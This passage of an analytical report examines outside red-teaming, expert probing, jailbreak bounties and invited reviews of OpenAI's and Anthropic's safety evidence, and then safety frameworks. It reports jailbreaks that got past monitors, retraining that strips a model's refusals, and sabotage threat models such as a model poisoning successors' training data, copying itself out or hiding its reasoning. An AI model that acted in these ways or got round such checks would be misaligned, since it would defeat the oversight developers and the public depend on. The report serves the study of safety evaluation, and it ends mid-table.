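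The GPT-5 card gives an example of this reuse. In an earlier campaign, people with doctorates relevant to biosafety had written difficult prompts to try to extract information that could help with weapons. OpenAI ran the prompts on its older model o3, which answered safely 82.9 per cent of the time, and on GPT-5's reasoning model, which did so 92.1 per cent of the time. These figures reflect the models' training alone, without the filters around them. The improvement is real, but it was measured on attacks OpenAI already knew about, so it cannot show how the model will respond to an approach nobody has tried.

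A finding may also lead to nothing more than a sentence in the system card. Readers learn that somebody looked at a risk, but often cannot tell whether the result affected the release.

### Expert probing

Expert probing aims to find out how useful the model's knowledge would be to someone who had already got past the safeguards, so refusals only hinder it. OpenAI therefore gives its biology panels a "helpful-only" model, which it has trained to answer every request, including harmful ones.

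OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one such panel. Seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. Some tasks required only knowledge, such as working out why an experiment had failed, while others required the model to operate software or websites. The experts then filled in a survey about how well the model had done, how much it would help users with different levels of training, and how it compared with other models and sources they knew.

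The experts gave the model an average of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. It answered knowledge questions roughly as well as a specialist but was less reliable when it had to use tools. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate would still need practical skills. The model also got some details wrong, and these errors could waste months of a moderately experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts were more worried about a novice with money and persistence.

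OpenAI calls this quantity "uplift", which strictly means the difference between the probability that a person succeeds with the model's help and the probability that the same person succeeds with only other resources, such as textbooks and a search engine. The panel observed neither probability because no novice took part, so it estimated the difference from the quality of the answers. Experts can judge well whether an answer is correct, but they also know what to ask and notice when the model goes wrong, so they may get more out of it than a novice would. The written comments are more informative than the average, which doesn't mean much because it comes from only seven people who chose their own tasks.

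OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, the level at which its safety framework requires extra safeguards. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but was acting out of caution after a series of small improvements across its models. The panel's ratings may have contributed to this decision, but OpenAI does not say in the system card how much they counted or what average rating would have changed the decision.

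Two other groups probed the same product. Experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tried to use it to design new biological threats and found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources. Eight people from SecureBio found it about as capable as o3 on most tasks but better at tasks that required finding and combining many sources, and thought this gave it some new abilities that a malicious user would value. The two results are compatible because Signature Science compared the product with existing resources and SecureBio compared it with o3.

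Partway through SecureBio's tests, the product apparently changed and began answering after a few seconds of reasoning instead of a long search, and its scores fell below o3's on some questions. Outsiders who test a model on the developer's servers can't prevent it from changing, and may not know why it did.

OpenAI says in its November 2025 post on outside testing that it convened a similar panel for GPT-5 and that both system cards report the exercise. However, the GPT-5 card lists five tests of biological and chemical capability, along with SecureBio's outside evaluation, but not the panel, so readers cannot learn from it how many experts took part or how they rated the model.

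Expert probing will also become harder as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues warned in 2024 that testers would need more and more knowledge to judge the risk of an answer. SecureBio has since reported that an unreleased model outscored every human specialist it was compared with on a test of practical virology. Experts can still say whether such a model seems useful, but they will have trouble grading advice better than their own.

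### Bounties and competitions

Campaigns and panels usually pay people for their time. A bounty pays only those who succeed, so the developer can invite many more people without knowing in advance who is skilled.

OpenAI's biology bounties reward a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications from people with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, and set them ten questions. The later bounty for GPT-5.5 used five, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned that bounty into a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI decides whether to pay smaller sums for partial successes.

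The size of the reward affects how much work a bounty attracts. Suppose a skilled researcher thinks she has a one in ten chance of succeeding if she works on the problem for 100 hours. A $25,000 reward is then worth $2,500 to her on average, or $25 an hour, and less if someone else might win first. Doubling the reward raises that to $50 an hour, which is still low pay for an experienced security consultant.

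For the same reason, a bounty that nobody wins is hard to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, or few capable people may have thought it worth trying. To tell the difference, one needs to know how many people took part and how long they worked, because payouts reflect only successful attempts.

Competitions can supply part of this information. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, let participants try to obtain answers about biological weapons from GPT-5. They made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports of success, a rate of just under one per cent. The safeguards interrupted them once every four messages on average. OpenAI's card includes the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate the success rate, but not the number of participants or the prize money.

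OpenAI sorted the successes into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. Its monitor, a second model that checks answers before the user sees them, would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were harmless answers counted by mistake. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the 58 had been chosen at random, zero misses would be consistent with a true failure rate of about five per cent, or about 14 of the 277 reports.

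### What the system cards report

For GPT-5, OpenAI counted more than 400 external testers and experts and over 5,000 hours of work, an average of about 12 hours each. Findings and responses varied widely across the main exercises. FAR.AI, listed in the table with Gray Swan, is an AI safety research organisation.

| Exercise on GPT-5 | Who took part | Effort | Finding | Stated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
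| Planning violent attacks | 25 people from defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security | Not given | Rated GPT-5 safer than o3 in 65% of blind comparisons | Data used to refine safeguards and policies |
| Hidden instructions in web pages and connected accounts | Two outside groups | Two weeks | 47 reports, 10 of them notable | Some fixes before release, others planned |
| Biological weapons, using programmers' access | 19 people with biology doctorates | 10 days, about 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful content | None; the monitor would have blocked all 3 |
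| FAR.AI's tests | Its researchers | 80 hours in one week | Partial weaknesses, and one possible way past the monitor that made the answers much worse | Some strengthening planned after release |
| Gray Swan's competition | Number not given | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports | None; the monitor would have blocked the real successes reviewed |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Government testers | Not given | Several jailbreaks, one of which got past every layer | Repair under way at publication |

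This is far more than a bare statement that outsiders tested the model, but it does not account for most of the people in the headline figure. Apart from Microsoft's staff, OpenAI gives team sizes for only two of the red-team campaigns, which had 44 members in total. The hours it itemises add up to about 460, less than a tenth of the total. OpenAI made geographic diversity a priority when it recruited its network, but the card does not give the testers' countries, so readers cannot tell whether people outside the English-speaking world had any real part in the work.

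The clearest evidence of a change concerns the hidden instructions. Outside groups reported specific weaknesses, and OpenAI says it updated its safeguards before release. OpenAI does not say in the card whether its own staff would have found the same weaknesses in time.

The British institute's testers had confidential information about how the monitor worked and which biological content it was meant to stop, and they found a jailbreak that got past every layer. The card mentions no comparable access for FAR.AI or for Gray Swan's participants, who found nothing as serious. The testers also differed in skill and time, so one case can't establish the cause, but it fits the view that outsiders find more problems when developers give them more information. OpenAI released the model before the repair was finished, arguing that anyone developing such a jailbreak would have set off many warnings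 and eventually lost their account.

OpenAI disclosed less about ChatGPT Agent. Several cybersecurity organisations looked for ways to make the product leak a user's data, and OpenAI says their work informed its defences. It withholds the details of the attacks and fixes to avoid helping future attackers. However, it could disclose how many serious faults were found and how many remained unfixed at launch, since those numbers would be of little use to an attacker.

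Press reports fill some of the gap, but they can contain errors. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had fixed 16 critical vulnerabilities before launch, and that 16 testers with doctorates had tried to extract dangerous biological information. It also credited these testers with finding that the model could pull together published work on new threats. The system card reports that finding in nearly the same words but attributes it to Signature Science, so the article may have merged two exercises.

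OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) opens by citing targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, along with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. These partners were trying the model on real work, so they should not be counted as red-teamers, though they may well have noticed safety problems.

### What testers may publish

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors for pre-release testing. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so readers can't tell which assessor signed which version, or whether individual red-teamers sign the same terms.

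The first excerpt lets assessors use their work in research and academic publications, provided the use is non-commercial and does not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission. Assessors must also submit the text for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit the review to those two grounds or set a deadline for OpenAI's response. An assessor would still need approval to publish accurate criticism that reveals no confidential information.

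The definition of confidential information also covers the outputs of unreleased models and any work an assessor produced using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public does not have it on the proposed date of publication. Some results can therefore stop being confidential once the model launches, but the definition also applies to particular versions and snapshots. An early version that OpenAI later improved may never reach the public, and neither will the helpful-only model. On a plain reading, the most informative findings about a model's dangerous abilities can stay confidential long after the product is on sale.

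A second excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential too. An assessor bound by this clause cannot show readers the contract under which she wrote her report unless OpenAI discloses the terms or gives permission. The appendix was an improvement, since outsiders can now at least discuss the wording.

A third excerpt, which seems to come from a different kind of agreement, is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. Researchers may publish non-commercial work on any generally available version without OpenAI's approval. They may also disclose what a law or court requires if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts gives assessors the right to warn a government or the public on their own initiative about a danger in an unreleased model, although the law may protect some disclosures regardless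 of the contract.

OpenAI has approved substantial reports for publication, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on its earlier model o1, and it says that payment never depends on an assessment's result. These facts suggest that it does not suppress everything unwelcome. However, published reports cannot show how often the company has refused permission, or how often an assessor softened a passage because they expected a refusal. Assessors who work inside the company have different terms.

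### Reassurance without assurance

Critics have long suspected that red-teaming does more for a company's reputation than for anyone's safety. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues raised this concern in the title of a 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them so. The researchers compared known cases and the research literature, and found that "red-teaming" covered exercises with different purposes, targets, participants and consequences. They accepted that companies might use the practice effectively in private, but objected to presenting it as the answer to every risk an AI model poses.

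In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), the New York research institute Data & Society called for going beyond tests of finished systems and giving the public a part in evaluating the harms of generative AI. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's campaigns, where testers may be free to attack the model however they like, but the company decides beforehand which kinds of failure it most wants to hear about and afterwards which of them count.

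At the 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, objected that companies write their own tests and "grade themselves". Outside testers solve part of this problem because they devise the attacks, but the developer still does the grading.

Developers have conceded much of the general point. Ahmad and colleagues cite Feffer and colleagues and agree that red-teaming is no panacea. Red-teaming findings describe one version of a model at one time, and the company may update the product a week later. The Frontier Model Forum says that even expert teams miss things, and that the most dangerous attacks may be found only after release, when many more people are looking for them. Both maintain that red-teaming is worthwhile because it finds faults that standard tests miss. The repairs to GPT-4o and GPT-5 support this claim, and it would be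 wrong to call those campaigns theatre.

It is harder to say whether the results are reassuring. In comparisons of GPT-5 with o3, the 25 testers who tried to plan violent attacks preferred GPT-5 on safety grounds 65 per cent of the time, and testers in a similar campaign on biological weapons preferred it 60 per cent of the time. OpenAI calls the first effect large, but the statistic it reports (Cohen's h, here 0.61) is medium by the usual convention. More importantly, a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be too dangerous to release, so a comparison can show that a model is safe enough only if somebody has established that its predecessor was.

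Outside readers of OpenAI's cards have disagreed about how much they prove. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, praised ChatGPT Agent's detailed card and extensive external red-teaming as a model for other developers. AI Lab Watch objected in *ChatGPT Agent* that it was very unclear how OpenAI got from test results to a level of risk, or what result would have worried the company. The two judgements are compatible, because a company can disclose a great deal about its tests without saying in advance what would count as failing them. Outside testing has grown, but Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that questions remained about both the science and the independence of the field.

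Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming must be accompanied by "externally specified thresholds" and by practices that make somebody accountable for the risks it uncovers. For GPT-5, however, OpenAI set the threshold itself, and its internal Safety Advisory Group judged that the safeguards had reduced the biological risk sufficiently. Outside testers supplied evidence for that judgement but had no vote on it.

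## Invited review of a developer's own safety evidence

Invited reviewers judge evidence that a developer has already gathered, rather than producing new measurements as testers do. They read the developer's results, ask how the company obtained them, and decide how well the results support its claims about safety.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For each major claim, it judges whether the company has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR itself believes the claim. These judgments can differ, because a claim may be true even if the company has argued for it badly.

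Many assessments combine review with testing. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, could do AI research. It relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with an employee. Anthropic also gave METR ten business days of access, which METR used to run a few tests of its own. METR called this an evaluation, although Anthropic had made most of the measurements.

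### When outsiders cannot repeat the experiment

Some safety claims depend on experiments that only the developer can run. OpenAI faced this in 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it planned to publish. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and train it further. Once they are public, the developer can't ban a user or withdraw the model. Testing whether the released version refuses dangerous requests reveals little about the risk, because an attacker can train the refusals away.

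*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained its own model as an attacker might. OpenAI assumed an adversary with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing. It first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, until the model refused almost none. It then trained the model further on biology problems, with a web browser, and separately on hacking competitions. The results were mostly below those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be under its threshold for "High" capability. In biology, the retrained model was level with other open models or slightly ahead of them.

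Outsiders would have struggled to repeat this work before the launch. OpenAI says it needed infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs", so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. The obstacle was partly a lack of access, since OpenAI could perhaps have let outsiders direct experiments on its own training systems. But that would have taken more time and trust than a review.

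Review is also the natural choice when the evidence is an internal company record, such as a staff survey, a log of past incidents or a model's training history. Testers can't recreate such records. If the records matter to a safety claim, outsiders have to examine the developer's copies or take its word for what they contain.

### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI's reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied whether AI agents can hack real systems. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, the methods and the test set-up. They could also question the paper's authors for an hour. Over several weeks, OpenAI shared records of the model's test runs and collected their recommendations in a structured form.

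The reviewers made 22 recommendations and labelled 12 of them highly urgent. OpenAI acted on nine of the highly urgent recommendations and two of the other ten.

Several of the changes concerned protocol debugging, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's existing test, ProtocolQA, used published procedures that a model might have seen during training. After the review, OpenAI added a test without this problem, apparently the one it calls TroubleshootingBench. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves and introduced errors.

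No model reached the score of an 80th-percentile human expert on the new test, which was reassuring. However, Wallace and colleagues report that gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models. This was less reassuring because OpenAI had based its case for release partly on the claim that gpt-oss would add little to what open models could already do.

OpenAI also began to separate failures caused by refusals from failures of ability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, and a reader might have mistaken the zero for a lack of knowledge. Other changes were to the text, such as spelling out the computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed an attacker with few resources would have.

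OpenAI published its reasons for declining the three remaining urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to use best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes several attempts and the best one is selected. OpenAI had already tried this in some places and expected little more from repeating all the tests.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA in deciding whether a model had reached the threshold, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
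- They proposed a comparison to show how far gpt-oss could help an attacker where closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models had rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would not reveal much.

The last reply explains why OpenAI's existing questions could not resolve the reviewers' concern, but it leaves that concern unanswered. If the stand-in questions are too mild for a closed model to refuse, someone would need to ask questions that it does refuse and see whether an open model answers them.

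This record makes the reviewers' influence measurable to a degree that is rare in AI safety. OpenAI published the total number of recommendations, so readers can calculate how many it declined. A developer that lists only the changes it made will look responsive no matter how many recommendations it declined. The reviewers also assigned the urgency ratings themselves, so OpenAI could not rate the recommendations it ignored as unimportant.

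The figures still need some care because OpenAI wrote the descriptions of the recommendations, and the count treats a clarified sentence the same as a new experiment. OpenAI says it provided reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt, but the card includes them only for the three urgent ones, not the other eight.

A developer may also adopt a recommendation but only partly carry it out. OpenAI says it clarified how it calculated human experts' scores. But its card describes 54 per cent on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, while its paper describes the same figure as their 80th-percentile score.

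It is also uncertain how much of the work OpenAI would have done anyway. The card lists extra training data on protocol debugging among the changes that followed the review. But Wallace and colleagues say they built a dataset for this skill because their own early experiments had shown it was the model's weakest. Both accounts may be true if the reviewers asked for more of something OpenAI had already started. Publishing the draft the reviewers saw would settle the question.

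OpenAI credits the reviewers with better tests and clearer reporting, and does not say that they affected its decision to release the models.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has repeatedly asked METR for reviews, so readers can compare how METR treated the company over a year. The material METR used varied greatly.

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample test data, written answers and conversations with staff |
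| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The report with five passages withheld from the public, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February 2026 Risk Report | The public report, an unpublished supplement, and material from the March review |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August 2026 Risk Report | Anthropic's internal version of the report alone |
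| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August 2026 Risk Report | A private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data |

Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model corrupting safety research, poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company. It concluded that the risk was very low. Its main reasons were that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not hide their reasoning while doing them, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

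METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the reviewers tried to check information they could not see. They gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Then they asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview, though a single interview is limited evidence about a whole company.

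The list exposed an error in Anthropic's account of its training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave the bad intentions out. Anthropic at first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

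This is the clearest case of influence in any of the reviews. Anthropic had committed to an answer and changed it after METR questioned it. A reviewer who only commented on the draft's logic would probably have missed the error.

METR's first draft listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published review listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the published issues were new, so more of the original issues no longer appeared than the totals suggest, but METR does not say that Anthropic fixed all of the missing ones.

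The three remaining significant issues concerned the limits of Anthropic's evidence. METR thought a model might act on bad aims by something like instinct, without writing them down, and that it might behave well because it recognised it was being tested. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models were not very capable.

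Anthropic also made the unusual request that METR comment publicly on its redactions. METR found that the redactions protected commercial secrets or information that could help with misuse, and struck a reasonable balance. It recommended that the public version summarise some withheld information about how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Anthropic added a statement that it had shared an estimate with METR. Readers learned that the estimate existed, but neither they nor METR could directly verify it.

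METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one that METR received on 3 March. Readers can compare METR's objections before and after Anthropic's revisions, which partly provides the dated record needed to test influence.

### A conclusion that METR accepted on other grounds

METR disagreed more sharply in May 2026. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's models had already reached the top scores on most of its automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

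In the survey, employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer they could choose was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

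METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises how Anthropic handled the survey replies. Anthropic contacted five employees who had initially chosen a different answer, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR notes that people may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation, although it has no particular reason to think Anthropic pressed the five hard. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether a threshold could be ruled out.

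One of the five had never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted this as a denial. METR classed the miscount as a significant issue. The correct count was 15 people who thought the chance was below 50 per cent and one who had not answered.

METR objected to the argument as well as the data. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR argued that if AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously and bring many of the same dangers as full automation.

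METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science.

Anthropic's response is only partly visible. METR again wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for expected changes. It dropped the complaint about the miscount from the second review in anticipation of a correction, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic made one. METR (2026) advised readers to use the original and promised another update if the changes differed materially from what it expected.

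The August 2026 Risk Report dealt more directly with research that AI speeds up without taking over. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic found AI had significantly sped up its AI research, but did not believe the pace had yet doubled. This was close to what METR had said was missing in May. However, Anthropic had been monitoring for signs of acceleration before METR's review, and had shown METR some of the results, so it may well have moved in this direction without METR.

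### An early-warning threshold

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the company's document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed while the company was reviewing their text. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

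The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more evidence. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

These two judgements are consistent because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a model reaches it while the danger is still small, which gives the developer time to prepare. Anthropic could have been right about the risk in July but wrong about whether it was time to prepare for a greater one. METR also said only that it was "plausible" that the models had crossed the threshold, not that they definitely had.

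The finding could have only a limited effect because METR published it almost four months after the day it described, when Anthropic had newer models. METR's earlier reviews were late too. It published them when Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were already in public use, so they could not have changed the decision to release those models, though they could affect later reports and decisions. It is not clear whether Anthropic has changed its view of the July threshold in response.

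METR published a wider assessment of AI research at Anthropic on the same day. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What Anthropic has promised

An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to asking outside experts for feedback on its reports about capabilities and safeguards. This commitment is easy to keep because it doesn't by itself entitle anyone to see private evidence, publish an opinion or receive an answer. Anthropic described its 2025 pilot report as practice for possible later obligations under the policy, so METR's first review went further than the company thought the policy required.

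The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report revealed a lot of new information the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Such openness is welcome, but it does not commit Anthropic to letting outsiders review the report.

Anthropic added broader commitments in the autumn. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it will show outsiders the private evidence and let them share their conclusions. This is a sensible answer to the problem of secrecy, but the company still decides what happens when a reviewer disagrees.

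### Whether a reviewer's agreement is independent confirmation

When METR agrees with Anthropic that a risk is low, their judgements are less independent than they look, because a reviewer who works from the developer's data will usually repeat any errors in that data.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's data are misleading and a 10 per cent chance that the company misinterprets sound data. Its conclusion is then unreliable 19 per cent of the time. A reviewer who catches four out of five misinterpretations but can't detect misleading data reduces this to about 12 per cent. More such reviewers with the same documents could not bring it below 10 per cent. METR's discovery about the chain of thought shows that a reviewer can sometimes catch bad data by asking questions, but this requires access to people and records beyond the report, which the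 reviewers of the misalignment section in October did not have.

The developer also chooses what to have reviewed. Anthropic itself disclosed in its August report that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors. The Next Web considers this the most serious matter in the document. METR's two reviews covered other sections, so its agreement with those sections offered no reassurance about the filters. In May, METR had said that it had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons and lacked the expertise to judge whether research in those fields might be automated first. A headline saying that an outside group "agreed with Anthropic's risk report" would omit these limits.

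For gpt-oss, SecureBio reviewed OpenAI's methods and tested the retrained model, which it found generally did better than DeepSeek R1, then the leading open model. After SecureBio finished, two newer open models came out, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself. Those internal comparisons provided much of the support for OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Outsiders had reviewed the method but had not independently confirmed the final comparison.

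Defenders of invited review can reply that reviewers do publicly disagree with developers. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and questioned its view of the threshold in November. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review but let it appear without redactions. It also went back to METR for more reviews, which a company that wanted only a favourable quotation would be unlikely to do. This is good evidence that METR did not simply approve whatever Anthropic gave it.

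METR's record is weaker evidence that the conclusions are right. METR has rejected arguments and questioned a threshold, but in the reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 it agreed each time that the risk was low. The models may have been low-risk, but the same pattern would appear if a reviewer found it easier to criticise an argument than to contradict a company's main conclusion, or if companies mostly sought reviews when they expected to pass. These explanations will be hard to separate until a reviewer examines a model that is in fact dangerous.

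Some reviewers do not rely on private evidence. Buck Shlegeris's classification of assessments includes an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). He lists it as an analysis whose conclusions did not depend on undisclosed company facts. Readers can check such a review, but a reviewer who had seen only Anthropic's published report could not have discovered that its statement about training pressure was wrong.

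A reviewer's agreement is most valuable when it rests partly on evidence that the developer did not supply. METR's verdict on Opus 4.6 had such support, because METR had tested the model and the public had used it for months. Outsiders have much less evidence about how fast a company's researchers are working or what its unreleased models can do. METR depended far more on what Anthropic showed it for its November judgement about the threshold.

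## Consultation on safety frameworks and model rules

Outsiders who test or review one model can affect what the developer does with that model. Comments on a safety framework, or on a developer's rules for how its models should behave, can also affect every later model. OpenAI sets out these rules in its Model Spec, and Anthropic in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

Safety frameworks now have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vague ones, because a promise to do something "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

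### Who comments on a framework, and when

Outsiders consulted before or during the drafting of a framework can question its whole approach, while those consulted after publication are more likely to get the wording corrected than the approach changed.

Anthropic has published a detailed history of its framework. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect some of the board's members. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but the procedure does not require it to show other outsiders a draft.

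Anthropic made its largest change in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The first version also committed it to pausing if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument is serious, but governments and people exposed to the risk might well have wanted to answer it before the policy took effect.

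Outsiders did comment after publication. Five weeks later, Anthropic issued version 3.1, which clarified two points that readers had noticed were unclear (Anthropic, 2026). One was a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, which could have meant that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant capabilities. The difference matters because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so a company could reach a productivity threshold well before a capabilities threshold. Version 3.1 also clarified that Anthropic could still pause development in situations the policy does not list. Neither change affected the decision to drop the unconditional commitment.

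Anthropic may have shown drafts to outsiders privately, but its changelog does not credit any. In July 2026 the company revised the same threshold again because of issues that had "come up in discussion", without saying who was involved. It publishes marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates but lists none for version 3.0, so readers had to compare the two texts themselves or rely on analyses such as GovAI's. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is sensible or just weakens a commitment.

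The frameworks contain less about whom other developers consulted. Stelling and colleagues looked for evidence that twelve developers had sought outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept, and nearly all scored zero. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and to information shared in industry forums. But reading research is different from asking people to comment on a draft, and other companies in those forums have commercial interests much like Google DeepMind's. OpenAI scored 90 per cent on a separate criterion because of its Safety Advisory Group, but that group is internal.

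G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had help writing its framework from SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. Stelling and colleagues, who did their study at SaferAI, placed G42 third out of the twelve and disclosed the connection in a footnote. G42 may have scored well because SaferAI gave it good advice, or because the advice and the scoring reflected the same view of what a framework should contain.

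### Conditional promises

Developers also qualify what their frameworks promise about outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote the phrases "as appropriate", from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and "when available and feasible", from OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues found a similar phrase at G42, which asks for expert advice "as deemed appropriate".

These conditions are reasonable, since a developer should not have to hire outsiders to test a trivial update, and sometimes no outside group has the necessary skills. But the developer decides whether the conditions hold, and can also affect them. If it gives evaluators only three days before a launch, it can truthfully say that a thorough outside test was not feasible. A framework could prevent this by naming the kinds of release that need outside evaluation and requiring the developer to explain any exception.

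In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria, several of which were about outsiders. A score of 100 per cent means the framework fully met the criterion.

| Commitment in the framework | Scores |
|---|---|
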